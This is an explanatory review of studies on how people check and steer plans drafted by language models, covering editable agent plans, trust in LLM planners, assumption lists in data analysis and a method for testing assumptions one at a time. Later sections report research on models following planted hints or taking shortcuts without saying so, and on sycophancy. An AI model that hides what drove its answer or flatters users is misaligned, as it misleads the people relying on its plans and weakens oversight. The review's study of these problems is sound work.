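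2. Conduct foreign exchange transactions. The first part of this step was to buy 10,000 euros, and the second was to sell 5,000 dollars.

A user comparing this plan with her request would find both trades, in the right order and with the right amounts. But the agent could take only one action for each main step, so it logged in, bought the euros and never sold the dollars. To fix the plan, the user had to split the second step into one step for each trade. The tutorial had explained this rule, but nothing in the plan's wording suggested that it mattered here.

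Only 10–13% of the people who could edit the plan ended up with both trades. None of those who couldn't edit it did, even if they checked every action, because they couldn't add a step once the agent had started.

The other two faulty drafts were the credit card plan, which lacked a step to look up the full card number from its last five digits, and the TV repair plan, which ended with a step that matched none of the agent's possible actions. The user had to delete that last step or override what the agent did. In total, participants deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. Deleting may have been the most common because users can see an unnecessary step but have to think of a missing one themselves.

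Of the 121 people who had the editing tools, 104 changed at least one plan. But one participant found planning difficult and wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." He et al. think the plans' clear, logical structure misled people into trusting them. This explanation is reasonable, but they didn't test it by giving anyone the same faulty plan in a messier form.

They suggest showing the agent's intended action beside each step of the plan. In the currency errand, a user would then have seen two trades beside a single purchase. This seems better than asking her to remember the rule, because she could see what her edits would do before approving the plan.

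GPT-3.5-turbo is far behind current models, which would probably avoid most of these mistakes, so the success rates are a poor guide to how today's agents perform. Participants also risked no money of their own and stood to gain only a £0.05 bonus for each good plan and each correct result. The difficulty of finding a fault in a tidy plan is more likely to persist with newer models.

### Explaining a plan and asking for another

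In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared two ways to help people judge a language model's plan. Thirty participants saw plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. Some plans came from conventional planning software, which searches systematically for a valid sequence of moves and was always right. The others came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and half of these were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and decided whether to accept each plan.

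People judged an average of 1.52 out of 2 plans correctly when they saw only the language model's plans, and 1.76 when they also saw explanations. This improvement was significant, but their trust didn't change significantly. A designer would want this result if the explanations had helped people catch bad plans without making them more trusting in general.

The researchers had written the explanations by hand, and each one stated whether the plan was right. One began, "This plan is wrong because the robot misses the steps". Participants read the explanations before judging the plans, whereas they judged the unexplained plans first and were told afterwards whether each was right. The comparison therefore shows mainly that people do better when told the answer, and even then they got about one judgement in eight wrong. A real model can't reliably supply such verdicts, because if it could detect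 that the robot had left a ball behind, it could correct the plan.

The other kind of help was refinement, in which participants chose between two lines of the plan and the model rewrote everything from the chosen line onwards. Trust afterwards averaged 4.45, compared with 3.85 for the model without refinement, while correct judgements fell to 1.38 out of 2. Neither difference was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed a revised plan was a corrected one, although the same model wrote the revision and could easily have repeated its mistake or made a new one. The results are consistent with this explanation, but they come from only two judgements per person and are too weak to confirm it.

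People trusted conventional software by far the most, with a trust score of 6.27 after they had learned whether its plans were right. They could tell the reliable software from the unreliable model, so trust did follow reliability here. But it helped them a great deal to learn after each plan whether it was right.

### Editable assumptions in data analysis

In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) built two tools that let people change a list of assumptions, which neither experiment above allowed. They had first watched 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT. These people typed 301 messages, 36 of which corrected an assumption the model had made, and they often had to read the model's code to work out what it had assumed.

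One of the new tools divided the analysis into small steps. For each step, it listed assumptions with the actions that followed from them, and wrote the code after the user approved or edited the list. The other first listed its assumptions about the whole task, column by column, then a plan and then the code. The researchers compared both with a chat tool that also listed assumptions but didn't let users edit them.

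Eighteen people who regularly analysed data did two tasks with each of the three tools. The researchers had chosen and altered the data so that the model always failed without help. One task was to find the five highest-rated Nivea products. The model misread the ratings and didn't recognise that the brand appeared under several names. An analyst who noticed the other names could add them to the list of assumptions.

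When participants said they had finished, a researcher checked the result and gave a hint if there was still a mistake.

| | Fixed list, with chat | Editable list for each step | Editable list for the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of control | Lowest | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |
| Tasks not completed, out of 36 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Hints needed | 13 | 8 | 10 |

With the editable lists, participants also found it easier to check the results and to intervene. But the tools didn't differ significantly in the number of hints or the time taken, and there were too few incomplete tasks to compare. The difference in hints did favour editing, and a study of 18 people could easily miss a moderate benefit. Kazemitabaar and colleagues write that future work should measure users' actual control as well as their sense of it.

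In 31 cases, participants said they had finished while a mistake remained. They were experienced analysts, and the researchers had told them that their job was to find the model's mistakes.

One participant said that with the fixed list they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical". This is a good argument for letting users edit the list, since inviting people to change something may encourage them to question it. But participants avoided some edits because changing an early assumption made the tool regenerate everything after it, which erased any corrections they had made further down. One person wanted the tool to highlight the parts that no longer fitted and leave them in place.

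### Who reads the list?

All three tools displayed assumptions, so the experiment can't show whether listing them helps. Testing that would require showing the list to some people and not others, with everything else the same. Studies of chatbots without such lists at least show what people overlook.

Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Visualizing*, watched 20 people with no training in charts use ChatGPT for three tasks each. Two of them got nearly identical line charts of film budgets and earnings, but with opposite trends. The model had used yearly averages in one and yearly totals in the other, without telling the users.

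Suppose ten films come out one year at $30 million each, and 25 come out in a later year at $20 million each. The average budget has fallen, but the total has risen from $300 million to $500 million. An investor would need to know which figure the chart shows, and she could learn this from one line reading "average budget per film".

She might not read that line. In 60 sessions, Lee and colleagues found only three attempts to check the data or method behind a chart. Several participants said they would trust ChatGPT more if it justified its choices, but people who want reasons may still not examine them. When participants noticed a problem, they often couldn't fix it, and 11 of their 16 attempts to tidy a cluttered chart failed.

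People may look more closely if they can act on what they see. *VizCopilot* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) let 14 people see and change which company documents a chatbot used for its answer. This helped them notice and correct wrong selections, but gave them limited help with checking the answer itself.

A tool could also make people respond to every item. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) randomly assigned students to accept or reject eight AI writing suggestions one at a time, to do the same with a written reason for each decision, or to accept suggestions in a batch. Researchers could give planners a list of assumptions in the same three ways, add a fourth group with no list, and plant one false assumption. They should count how many people correct it and how many change a true one, since the alarm errand showed that edits can do harm.

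Marking the doubtful items might save planners time, but it may not be enough to improve their judgement. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment with 400 people that tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but they generally didn't make people better at telling when to rely on the model.

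### When the list plays no part in the plan

A planner using rule-based software such as the Strategy Development Assistant can be sure that the listed assumptions helped to produce the result, even though the list may be incomplete or partly false.

A language model writes its answer a little at a time, and each piece depends on the request and on what it has already written. A list of assumptions can therefore influence the plan only if the model writes the list first, and even then it may not. For example, the model might write "the road carries 1,200 cars an hour" and then give an evacuation time that it took from a similar town in its training text.

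Experiments with planted hints show that a model's stated reasons can leave out what decided its answer. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, in *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, gave models questions containing a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured A. They then trained the models in a setting that rewarded following the hint. After ordinary training, 88% of the answers used a hint without mentioning it. Siegel and Turpin, in *Beyond the Black Box*, explain that the model would write an argument for A instead. A reader could check every line of that argument without learning about the hint.

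*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) discusses safety at Google. In a small training run there, the share of a model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to the safety card quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

Stated reasons can still be informative, however. After Turpin and colleagues trained a model to admit when hints had influenced it, its rate of exploiting hints without acknowledging them fell to 6%. The model still followed the hints, but readers could see that it had.

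*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) provides further evidence that a model's stated assumptions can be connected to its behaviour. The researchers asked models what they assumed about the user, such as that the user wanted validation. These statements correlated with sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The researchers also found patterns inside the models that matched the statements, and reduced the sycophancy by adjusting those patterns. This is stronger evidence than a correlation alone, but it concerns assumptions about users. A list of facts about roads and rivers might be less closely connected to the plan a model drafts. Planners also can't usually adjust the inside of the model they use.

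### Changing one assumption at a time

She can, however, test a list from the outside by changing one assumption and checking whether the plan changes as it should. Suppose she asks a language model how long it would take to evacuate the river town of 12,000 people. It answers "4 hours" and lists 2.5 people per car and a road that carries 1,200 cars an hour. She could test it like this:

1. Before making any change, work out what the answer ought to become.
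2. Run the original request several times, because a model can give different answers to the same question.
3. Change one assumption, leave everything else alone, and run the request several times again.
4. Change something that shouldn't matter, and check that the answer stays the same.

The results might look like this:

| Change | Correct answer | Model's usual answer | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
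| None | 4 hours | 4 hours | |
| The road carries 600 cars an hour | 8 hours | 8 hours | The model uses the road's capacity |
| Each car carries 2 people | 5 hours | 4 hours | The model lists this assumption but doesn't use it properly |
| The mayor hopes to finish in 3 hours | 4 hours | 3 hours | The mayor's hope affects the answer, though it isn't on the list |

The last row works like the hint about the professor. The planner could have read the list of assumptions many times without suspecting that the mayor's hope mattered. But to test whether it did, she first has to think of the mayor.

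Repeating the runs matters because the model's answer can vary by chance. If the original request produces "4 hours" nine times and "5 hours" once, a single answer of "5 hours" after a change is weak evidence that the change had an effect. Plans are harder to compare than numbers, so she should decide in advance which part to compare, such as the departure time of the last bus.

This test shows the planner whether her correction will carry through to the plan. If the timetable changes but the opening times of the shelters don't, she knows to correct those herself. The test doesn't show how the model reached its first answer. When she types "600 cars an hour", she gives the model a new fact and makes it prominent, so the model may use that number even if it didn't use its own figure of 1,200 before.

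An agent can still fail to follow a plan that passes the test. In the errands that He and colleagues studied, about a third of the plans with the top grade led to a wrong result, mostly because the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a usable action. The planner therefore has to check the agent's actions as well as the assumptions.

For calculations, the planner can get a more dependable answer by asking the model to write a spreadsheet or a short program that produces it. The figure of 1,200 is then in a cell, and changing it changes the result every time, as in a rule-based tool. She or a colleague still has to check the formulas, but only once for each version. The spreadsheet doesn't show why the model put the hospital first in the timetable, though, so she would still have to judge that decision herself.
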